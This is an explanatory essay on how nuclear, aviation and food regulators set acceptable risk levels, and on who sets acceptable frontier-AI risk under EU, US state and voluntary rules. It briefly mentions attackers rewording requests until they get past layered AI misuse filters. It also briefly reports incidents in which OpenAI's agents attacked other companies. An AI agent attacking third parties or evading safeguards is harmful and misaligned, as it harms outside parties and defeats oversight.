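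British law does not define "grossly disproportionate". The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written by an independent taskforce, criticised an overly conservative culture and argued that the government, not individual regulators, must set the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. It also gave an expert panel until June to define "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" for the nuclear sector, and said ministers could step in if they found the result unsatisfactory.

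Regulators aim to keep the public's dose from a nuclear site to 0.02 millisieverts a year. Ministers object that the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources, and say the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. But they are keeping the standard model of radiation harm, in which even the smallest dose adds a proportionate risk. On that model an upgrade has a tiny health benefit, so the dispute is about how much money that benefit is worth.

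### Counting deaths as well as risk

A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people could die in one accident, so the same limit applies to a reactor in a desert and one beside a city. Regulators who want to limit large accidents use an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (*F*) of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N*. Both axes are usually logarithmic. The regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and the plant's curve must stay below it.

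F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early version of this in 1967, measuring the severity of each accident by the amount of radioactive iodine it released.

A limit line usually has the form

*F* = *k* / *N*ᵃ

where *k* sets the height of the line and *a* sets how steeply it falls. If *a* = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. The Netherlands has used *a* = 2 for hazardous plants, with ten deaths allowed once in 100,000 years. The American advisory committee's 1980 proposal gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, which had much the same effect as setting *a* = 1.2.

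| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit if *a* = 1 | Yearly limit if *a* = 1.2 | Yearly limit if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The committee wanted operators to have a reason to make catastrophes less likely. A steeper line can also reflect that a single accident with a thousand deaths may overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and destroy trust in an industry, while a thousand accidents with one death each would not. Estimates are least reliable for the rarest accidents, so a steeper line also adds a margin where it is most useful.

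The objection to a steeper line is that it gives a death more weight when other people die in the same accident. With *a* = 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. A regulator who used this weighting could spend money on preventing the large accident when the same money could have saved up to four times as many people from separate accidents.

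The height of the line is just as open to dispute. General Atomics, a reactor company, proposed two alternative lines around 1980. For accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the line for its "balanced" risk policy allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths, and the line for its "emphasized" policy only 0.1.

### Three ways to find the number

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour by comparing the death rates of various activities with their benefits. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as the electricity supply. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

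In 1981 Starr proposed limiting the risk of death from nuclear power to 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which he took to be the level of routine risk that people normally accept. The British limits and the American 0.1% rule also use existing risks as a benchmark, but each leaves open which risks to compare and how far below them to set the limit.

The trouble with this method is that people put up with many risks because they do not know about them or cannot afford to avoid them. If past regulators were too lax, their mistakes become the standard for the next technology.

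In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies, from handguns to nuclear power, and to say how much safer each should be. The participants thought most of the activities were too risky, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people had accepted the current levels of risk. They would allow more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but were stricter about risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar or especially dreaded.

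Seventy-six people from one civic group cannot represent the public. Even a large survey would have problems, since answers depend on how researchers phrase the question and what people happen to know, and respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up for it.

Cost-benefit analysis is used to judge whether reducing a risk is worth the money, which requires putting a price on preventing a death. In 1980 the American advisory committee tentatively proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and $5 million to prevent an early one. An industry body proposed $100 for each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed, and equated this with $1 million per life saved. In 1982 the Commission proposed $1,000 per person-rem, or $10 million per life by the same conversion. The Commission dropped the figure from its final policy after the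 advisory committee warned that cost-benefit analysis might come to dominate decisions.

Even with an agreed price, the method adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living nearby while people further away share the benefits. *Managing risks to the public*, a UK government guide for officials, recommends the method for estimating how much society wants to spend on safety, but also recommends finding out what worries the public and why.

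People may never have examined the habits that Starr's method relies on, and they have never had to bear the consequences of the opinions they give in surveys. Cost-benefit analysis can take its monetary values from either method, so it has the same weaknesses. A regulator can reasonably use all of these methods to narrow the range of acceptable risk, but will still have to choose a level within it.

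### Food safety and the division of labour

Food regulators often limit a dose instead of a probability. For an additive, toxicologists traditionally find the highest daily dose that has no harmful effect on laboratory animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for differences between animals and humans, and another for differences among humans. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable daily intake is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. The factor of 100 is a rule of thumb that includes a decision about how cautious to be.

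Regulators may be unable to assume that any dose of a cancer-causing substance is safe. In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat should add no more than 1 in 100 million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. In 1977 it settled on 1 in a million, mainly because it thought the stricter limit would do little more to protect public health.

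In the same period, critics accused American agencies of bending their scientific findings to fit the rules they wanted. Congress had the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examine whether a separate institution should assess risks. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), became known as the Red Book. It divided risk assessment into four steps:

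1. Identify whether a substance can cause harm.
2. Estimate how the harm varies with the dose.
3. Estimate how much of the substance people are exposed to.
4. Combine these into an estimate of the risk, with its uncertainties.

Risk management, the choice of what to do about the risk, came afterwards and could take account of costs, law and politics. The Council recommended that agencies keep a conceptual distinction between assessment and management, and publish the assessment before deciding what to do. But it advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation, since they need to know what decisions their work will inform. It also recognised that assessors have to choose assumptions where data are missing, and that these choices can involve policy as well as science.

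The principles of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that sets food standards, call for a functional separation between risk assessors and decision-makers, to protect the integrity of the science and reduce conflicts of interest. Independent experts convened by the UN's food and health agencies estimate the risk from an additive, and the Commission, whose members are governments, decides on the standard. The decision-makers should also agree in advance, after consulting the assessors and others, on how to handle gaps in the evidence. That way, the people accountable for the assumptions consider at least some of them directly.

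The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave a similar distinction legal force in 1995. Under its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, each member state chooses the level of protection it considers appropriate, even if this is stricter than the Codex standard. The state must base its measures on a risk assessment and restrict trade no more than it needs to achieve that level. It must also avoid arbitrary differences in the levels of protection it sets for comparable risks if these differences discriminate against other countries or disguise a trade barrier.

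In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body applied the rule in two cases. In one, it ruled against a European ban on hormone-treated beef because Europe had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. In the other, it agreed that Australia could in principle aim for zero risk of importing fish diseases. But it ruled against Australia's restrictions on salmon, partly because the country was much less strict about herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. So a state may choose any level of risk, but other states can challenge its restrictions if they lack evidence or are too inconsistent.

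In 1996 the National Research Council partly retreated from the Red Book's sequence. *Understanding Risk* argued that a technically sound analysis can fail if it answers the wrong question. For instance, analysts might calculate how many cancers an incinerator will cause, when the people living near it are mainly worried about their children's asthma. The Council therefore recommended that, before an analysis begins, officials, scientists and the people affected discuss which harms matter, and that they return to the discussion as results come in.

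Under this approach, scientists would still be responsible for getting the facts right, but they would no longer choose alone which facts to look for. The approach is slower than the Red Book's sequence, and the people with time to attend meetings may not represent everyone at risk. A separate dispute concerns how far assumptions and values shape the estimates themselves.

### What carries over to AI

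At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, AI developers and people from aviation and nuclear power also discussed whether AI could have similar limits. The published account mentions the familiar obstacles of few past incidents and many uses, and adds that frontier models are new and keep changing. Some participants replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

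The history partly supports that reply. Farmer proposed his criterion eight years before anyone had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk. But the final American goals came 19 years after his proposal, and the engineers could build their estimates from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, while AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of their systems.

The aviation limit would be hard to copy for AI because it started from a known accident rate, and regulators could check it against decades of flying. The nuclear goals are a better model. Nuclear regulators expected their risk estimates to be poor, so they also required protections that would help even if the estimates were wrong, such as strong containment and sites away from cities.

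AI models also lack a fixed use. The FAA approves a particular aircraft design, which airlines then operate and maintain by approved procedures, whereas users keep finding new things to do with a released model. The FAA's treatment of evacuation equipment is closer to AI. When nobody can define the scenarios well enough to calculate a probability, a regulator can require specific protections instead, as frameworks based on capability thresholds do.

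Adversaries are probably the biggest difference between AI and these industries. If two independent pumps each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, both will fail about once in a million. Two misuse filters that each miss one request in a thousand do not give the same assurance, because an attacker will keep rewording a request until it gets past both, and may then publish the method. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. An AI framework that left out deliberate misuse would omit most of the risk it is meant to address. For physical security, the Commission specifies what kind of attackers a plant must be able to repel. An AI regulator could similarly require safeguards to withstand a month of attempts by a skilled team with a given budget.

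The scale of the harm is another problem. Extending the lines in the F–N table to an accident with a million deaths gives a limit of one accident in 10 billion years for *a* = 1 and one in a million billion years for *a* = 2. No developer could show that it met either limit, and the choice of slope alone changes the limit by a factor of 100,000.

Participants in Paris also warned against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence differs, because cybercrime is well established and the risks from autonomous AI are more novel. A regulator could therefore start with numerical limits for cyber attacks and rely on required protections for other dangers.

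An AI regulator could also test its limits before making them binding, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its provisional safety goals. From 1983 to 1985, the commission kept the goals out of licensing while staff compared them with a few of its past regulatory decisions. The decisions mostly agreed with the goals, but staff found that this depended on how they applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. An AI regulator could check for the same problem by comparing its proposed limits with past model releases.

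## Who sets the acceptable level of AI risk today

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a numerical limit on risk like those in the American nuclear safety goals. The European Union and three American states instead require companies to write their own risk criteria and show them to officials or the public. How much these rules constrain a company depends on who writes the criteria, who checks them, and whether anyone can reject them as too lax.

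### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models). The central duty, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, is to "assess and mitigate" such risks. The article does not specify how much risk may remain.

The detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and companies and civil society groups commented on several drafts. Of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and Marta Ziosi co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A company that does not sign the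 code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

A signatory first lists the systemic risks its model could pose. The code requires the list to include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. This limits which risks a company can choose to leave out. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but a signatory must still assess manipulation.

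For each risk, the company writes scenarios, models how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimates can be numbers or qualitative scores such as "moderate".

The company then defines risk tiers, which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier above any the model has reached. OpenAI's highest cyber level is Critical, which Astra has reached, so a signatory with the same levels and a similar model would have to define a higher one.

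Next, the company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must justify this method and include an "appropriate" safety margin, though the code doesn't specify how large. The margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers bypass.

Finally, the company may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the model or keeps it off the market, and repeats the assessment.

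The code does not specify what level of risk is acceptable at any step. To use invented figures, one company could accept one extra biological catastrophe every thousand years, another could accept one every ten thousand years, and both could complete every step.

The code includes one comparison with other companies' models. A signatory can skip the security rules for a model less capable than one anybody can already download. This argument from marginal risk is fairly safe, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

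Outsiders have a small part in the process. Samwald and colleagues list interviews with lay people and community consultations as ways to gather information about a risk, but do not require a company to ask anyone how much risk it should accept. A company must state in its framework whether governments or other outside parties influence the decision to go ahead, but it can answer that they don't.

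### What the Commission can do about a lax criterion

Each signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, the company also sends a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Officials can therefore check some of the measurements themselves, but the code does not require them to approve the model before its release.

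On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The Commission's online text of the Act sets out these powers in three articles.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the company's information is insufficient or when investigating a systemic risk. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint experts to carry out evaluations and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

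Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It may also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this step is harsher, the only condition for it is the general one that any request must be necessary and appropriate. A company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

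Under *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or fails to comply with such a request, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can therefore reject a company's criterion as too lax, at least in effect. But it would have no published limit to cite, and the company could reply that it had met a criterion it had properly justified. That reply would not be decisive because, as Samwald and colleagues note, following the code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. If the dispute reached the Court of Justice, judges might rule on how much risk is too much. Such rulings could set a limit case by case, though probably only after the models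 in question had been on sale for years.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

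*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as warning that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He was responding on 11 September to the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said it could also open investigations. The questions that have become public concern testing, monitoring and incidents, not how much risk a company accepts.

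Virkkunen argued in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. This rule is stricter than the code, which allows a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Taken literally, her rule would have kept Astra off the market, and it would also give companies a reason to stop calling their models dangerous.

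Reviewing these justifications requires enough people who can spot a weak one. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, though they expected the duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

### Risk that someone judges acceptable

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a company must manage the risks of such a system until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but in practice it is usually the company, because it runs the risk management process.

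Article 9 gives the judge more direction than the frontier rules do. The company must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP because it makes no allowance for cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that a company can "reasonably" reduce, and it calls for an appropriate balance in applying the requirements. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal paper, proposes linking acceptable residual risk to ALARP and proportionality, which would let companies take cost into account.

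The company must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined beforehand. For example, a recruitment tool might have to rank equally qualified men and women alike in at least 98% of trials (an invented figure). The frontier rules have no such requirement, since the code allows even a qualitative risk score. But a performance threshold is easier to test than a threshold for how likely a catastrophe is, and the company picks the level in both cases.

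The Commission can ask European standards bodies to write "harmonised" standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. For Article 9, a standards committee has drafted EN 18228. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German association for electrical engineering, describes it as a structured process for identifying, assessing and controlling risks. Such a standard can set out how a company should reach a judgement without specifying how much risk to accept. It may still influence the result, for instance through the factors it allows a company to weigh.

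The duties will not apply for some time because the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postpones them.

Frontier models could also come under harmonised standards. Article 55 lets companies rely on the code only until such a standard is published. Companies that followed the standard would then be presumed to comply, a presumption the code does not give them. If the standard included a level of acceptable risk, its drafters would in effect set that level for every company that wanted the easiest route to compliance. Critics object to giving a standards body that role.

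### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law applies to about five to eight companies.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute either to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). OpenAI uses similar figures in its Frontier Governance Framework.

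"Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched risks, but the definition sets no probability threshold. It determines which risks a company has to write about and doesn't prohibit anything, so a company can describe a catastrophic risk, explain what it is doing about it and release the model.

The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill confirms that the harm must also come from a single incident. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, the average successful attack costs about $0.8 million. If AI helped criminals carry out 10,000 separate attacks of that size, the damage would total $8 billion, but each attack would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

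All three states also exclude some risks from the definition. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, one exclusion covers information that is already public in substantially similar form. The legislatures have therefore also chosen a baseline, since they count only what a model adds to public information. The exclusion will cover more as more of what models can explain becomes public.

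New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the bill still set a limit on risk, and a court could have decided that a company had exceeded it.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's, and she signed them in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a large developer must now publish a framework describing how it handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties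 for large developers apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company with $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that it gives a new state office authority to make rules. The office might ask companies for more detailed thresholds, but setting a limit on risk without the legislature would be a much bigger step.

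Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It can therefore relax a threshold as long as it explains why. It must also send the state emergency agency a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). This reporting requirement is probably one of the more useful provisions, since most of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

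Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires an independent auditor to check each year, starting in 2028, whether a large developer complies with the act. In the earlier example, one company accepts an extra catastrophe every thousand years and the other accepts one every ten thousand years. Both could pass this audit if they published their thresholds and kept to them. The auditor would have no grounds under the act to fail the first company for setting a limit ten times looser.

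An audit still makes it harder for a company to publish a strict limit and quietly ignore it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except those made in good faith. Penalties match New York's. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce them, so members of the public who think a threshold is too lax cannot sue under the act.

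### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

These arrangements for supervising a company do not specify what the supervisors should consider too dangerous. A board committee could set a stricter limit than the company's managers would, but the company would still be setting its own limit.

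### Testing institutes

Governments have set up institutes with the expertise to test frontier models. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute. The experts behind the EU code praise it for recruiting leading researchers although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute has said since its early days that it is not a regulator, that its evaluations are not meant as declarations that a system is safe, and that it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

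The institute has good technical reasons for declining to certify models. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if the model fails the test, the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. Nobody has told the institute how much risk is tolerable, either, so if it certified models it would have to choose a level itself.

The EU's scientific panel has slightly more influence, since its alerts can lead to an official investigation. But the Commission decides what to do about the result.

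### Who decides, and what disclosure can achieve

| Rule | Who writes the criterion | Who checks it | Can anyone reject it as too lax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company | The AI Office, using unredacted documents | In effect the Commission, subject to the courts |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The company, with the help of standards if it wishes | Mainly national authorities, once the duties apply | Possibly, but the Act gives no level to compare it with |
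| California SB 53 | The company | State officials | Not under the act |
| New York RAISE Act | The company | State officials, from 2027 | Not under the act as it stands |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | State officials and, from 2028, an independent auditor | Not under the act |
| White House accord | The company | An external auditor and a board committee | Nobody with legal power to do so |

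Companies therefore set the level of acceptable risk almost everywhere. Technical bodies measure the risk, write procedures and may one day draft a standard that includes an acceptable level, but no law yet requires them to set that level.

Legislatures have mostly used numbers to decide who and what the rules cover, such as $500 million in revenue, 50 casualties, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the compute threshold as under review.

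A duty to disclose a threshold is different from a limit on risk, though a company can satisfy both with the same document. A hotel that accepted one drowning a year could comply with a council rule to post its chosen drowning limit by displaying that number beside the pool. If the council instead set a limit of one in 100,000 a year, the hotel would have to close the pool or make it safer.

Disclosure does put some pressure on companies. Journalists and rivals can compare companies' thresholds, staff can object when managers ignore them, and a company that relaxes a threshold has to do so in public. But disclosure works best when a company publishes something specific. A company that promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk discloses very little, and an auditor would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

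It also works best when the people at risk can act on what they read. A parent who dislikes the hotel's sign can take the children elsewhere, but someone who might die in an AI-assisted biological attack cannot avoid that risk by refusing to use the model.

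## The argument that technical bodies should not set the level alone

Companies decide for themselves how much AI risk is acceptable almost everywhere, and the obvious alternative is to give the job to independent experts. A standards committee or a testing institute understands the tests and has less to gain from a release. But several writers on AI governance think that a technical body should not set the level alone, whether it is a committee like this or a company's own safety team. They differ in emphasis, but their argument has roughly this form:

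1. Anyone who releases a model accepts some risk, because no safeguard is perfect.
2. How much risk to accept depends on how one weighs harms against benefits, how much one would give up for extra safeguards, and how cautious one is when the estimates are uncertain.
3. Skill at measuring risk gives nobody special authority over these weights.
4. The people who bear the risk have a claim to a say in it.
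5. So the level of acceptable risk needs a decision by someone who answers to those people.

Holding a model back also harms anyone it would have helped, so a cautious expert has no neutral option. The three weights come from Koessler and colleagues, who call them the key normative trade-offs in setting a risk threshold. Even if experts have no special authority over these weights, it doesn't follow that anyone else has more. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that the people at risk should have a say, because they could die as a result of a decision they had no part in.

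### A case in which everyone agrees on the facts

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. It also helps doctors save five people a year who would otherwise have died. (These figures are invented, and everyone involved accepts them.)

The expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one a year. Someone who judges by expected value would release the model, because it saves five lives for each expected death.

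Someone else applies the steep Dutch limit, under which the allowed frequency of accidents falls with the square of the number of deaths. It allows accidents with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, so it allows accidents with 10,000 deaths only once in 100 billion years. The model exceeds this limit by a factor of ten million. A looser limit of the same shape would hardly help, because any version that permitted this model would also have to allow 100 accidents a year with ten deaths each.

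Better measurement would probably not end the disagreement. The first person would accept the model at any chance of disaster up to 1 in 2,000, above which the expected deaths would exceed the five lives saved. The second would accept it only at 1 in 100 billion or less. They would disagree about every estimate in between, a 50-million-fold range.

People can disagree about safeguards for the same model. Suppose an extra filter would halve the chance of disaster, preventing half an expected death a year, but also block some medical work, so that doctors would save four people a year instead of five. Someone who goes by expected value would leave the filter off, while someone who is especially worried about catastrophes would want it.

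Now suppose the analysts think there is a 10% chance that they have missed something and the true risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The expected deaths rise to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 a year, which is still below five. But a cautious person might want to be 95% sure that the model does more good than harm, and so would reject it.

Expected value gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together, so it is not a neutral choice, though it can look like one because it only requires multiplication. Someone can think those deaths deserve extra weight without making a mathematical mistake.

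The example also leaves out who benefits. If the five patients live in countries whose hospitals can afford the model, but the disaster could strike anywhere, many of the people at risk would not benefit. They could reasonably want a say in the decision even if the total benefits of release outweigh the risks.

### Companies, standards bodies and regulators

People who make this argument are worried about different bodies. Koessler and colleagues compare companies with regulators. They think regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds and have better incentives, because a company does not bear most of the harm its model might do to the public. This is a strong reason not to leave the level to companies, but a weaker reason to keep it from technical bodies, since a regulator may consist mostly of experts. A regulator has a better claim to set the level than a standards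 committee does because elected politicians define its task and can overrule it.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) directly discusses standards bodies. The draft Act required companies to reduce the risks of "high-risk" systems "as far as possible". European rules for medical devices already used this wording, with odd results, although it seems to leave no room for weighing risk reduction against other considerations.

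In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that let medical device manufacturers consider cost when they reduced risk. Later guidance ruled out economic considerations in Europe. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safety measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done enough. As far as Fraser and Bello y Villarino can tell, the term means something like current good practice in the industry.

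A rule that seemed to avoid judging acceptable risk had thus left that judgement to whoever defined good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect the same to happen with AI, where standards committees or large technology companies might define good practice. They doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to make such judgements about fundamental rights, because their committees are typically filled with industry insiders who have little experience with human rights.

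Fraser and Bello y Villarino are also critical of how companies set the level. Google had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept so that OpenAI did not outcompete it. They concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that it changed its level for commercial reasons, without regard to how much risk was in the public interest. They prefer the European Commission's own earlier statement that judging what risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

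The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with "technically feasible", which addresses part of the criticism, but companies and standards committees still have to judge when a risk is acceptable. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, object to leaving that judgment to them. They are concerned with risks to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

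When regulators limit workplace exposure to a chemical, they can study the dose at which it starts to cause harm. Orwat and colleagues argue that science can likewise explain how an AI system comes to discriminate, but cannot determine how much discrimination to accept. Even which errors to avoid depends on the setting. Doctors usually worry most about missing a disease, while criminal courts worry most about convicting an innocent person.

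Courts and legislatures normally decide when one right may give way to another, and they ask whether the restriction serves a pressing social need or the public interest. Orwat and colleagues point out that a company making the same decision weighs other people's rights against its own profits. They think standards bodies are also poorly suited to making it, because these bodies do not represent society and the groups taking part have very unequal resources. They want democratic processes to settle such questions before the remaining ones are delegated to companies and committees.

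Only part of this argument applies to catastrophic risk. Orwat and colleagues hold that nobody should trade off human dignity at all, and warn that putting numbers on rights can make some violations seem acceptable. A framework for catastrophic risk cannot avoid such trade-offs, since it has to tolerate some chance of deaths. But their complaint about who decides applies at least as strongly to a biological weapon as to a biased recruitment tool, because a rejected applicant may be able to appeal, while someone killed by a weapon cannot.

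In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about companies setting the thresholds alone. They want government, academia and civil society to help set them, and note that food and drug manufacturers are not the only judges of their own products' safety. They don't regard cross-industry initiatives as clearly independent either, because leading AI developers provide nearly all the funding.

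But Newman and colleagues would also give technical bodies more power than they have now. They want independent oversight to go beyond the testing that government AI safety institutes do and help determine thresholds, and they include standards bodies among the independent participants. This fits the argument as long as the experts share the decision with people who answer to the public. An institute that set the threshold alone would be independent of the companies but no more accountable than they are to the people at risk.

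The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts part of the argument. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the normative trade-offs behind risk thresholds as difficult and calls for "a multilateral discussion involving stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle". Elsewhere it names developers, deployers and regulators as the participants in AI development, so the discussion might not include people who have never used AI but could die in an AI-assisted attack. In the meantime the Forum favours capability thresholds as a compromise, but setting them still means deciding how much risk is acceptable before that discussion has taken place.

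### Knowledge, speed and public judgement

Legislators usually know little about AI, and much of the relevant information belongs to companies and intelligence agencies. A technical body can help without making the decision. It could draw up a table of possible limits that shows, for each one, which existing models would fail, what the safeguards would cost and which benefits people would lose. A legislator can choose a row without understanding how the models work. The experts would still influence the choice through the rows they offered and the assumptions behind them, so it would be wise to have a second group check the table.

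Law is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but gained the power to enforce its rules for the most capable models only in August 2026. Goodman (2023) explains in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* that the EU began to delegate technical details to standards bodies in the 1980s partly to keep up with innovation. Industry experts have up-to-date knowledge and can revise a standard faster than legislators can amend a law. Goodman thinks the approach has worked well for products such as toys and explosives.

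But politicians keep control of political choices only if they make them before they delegate. EU guidance therefore calls for precise legal requirements. Goodman argues that the draft AI Act left hard questions open, such as how representative a set of medical data must be and how much privacy people should give up to make it so. Standards bodies would have had to answer these questions or leave them to companies, although the bodies' members come from industry and are not accountable to the public as legislators are.

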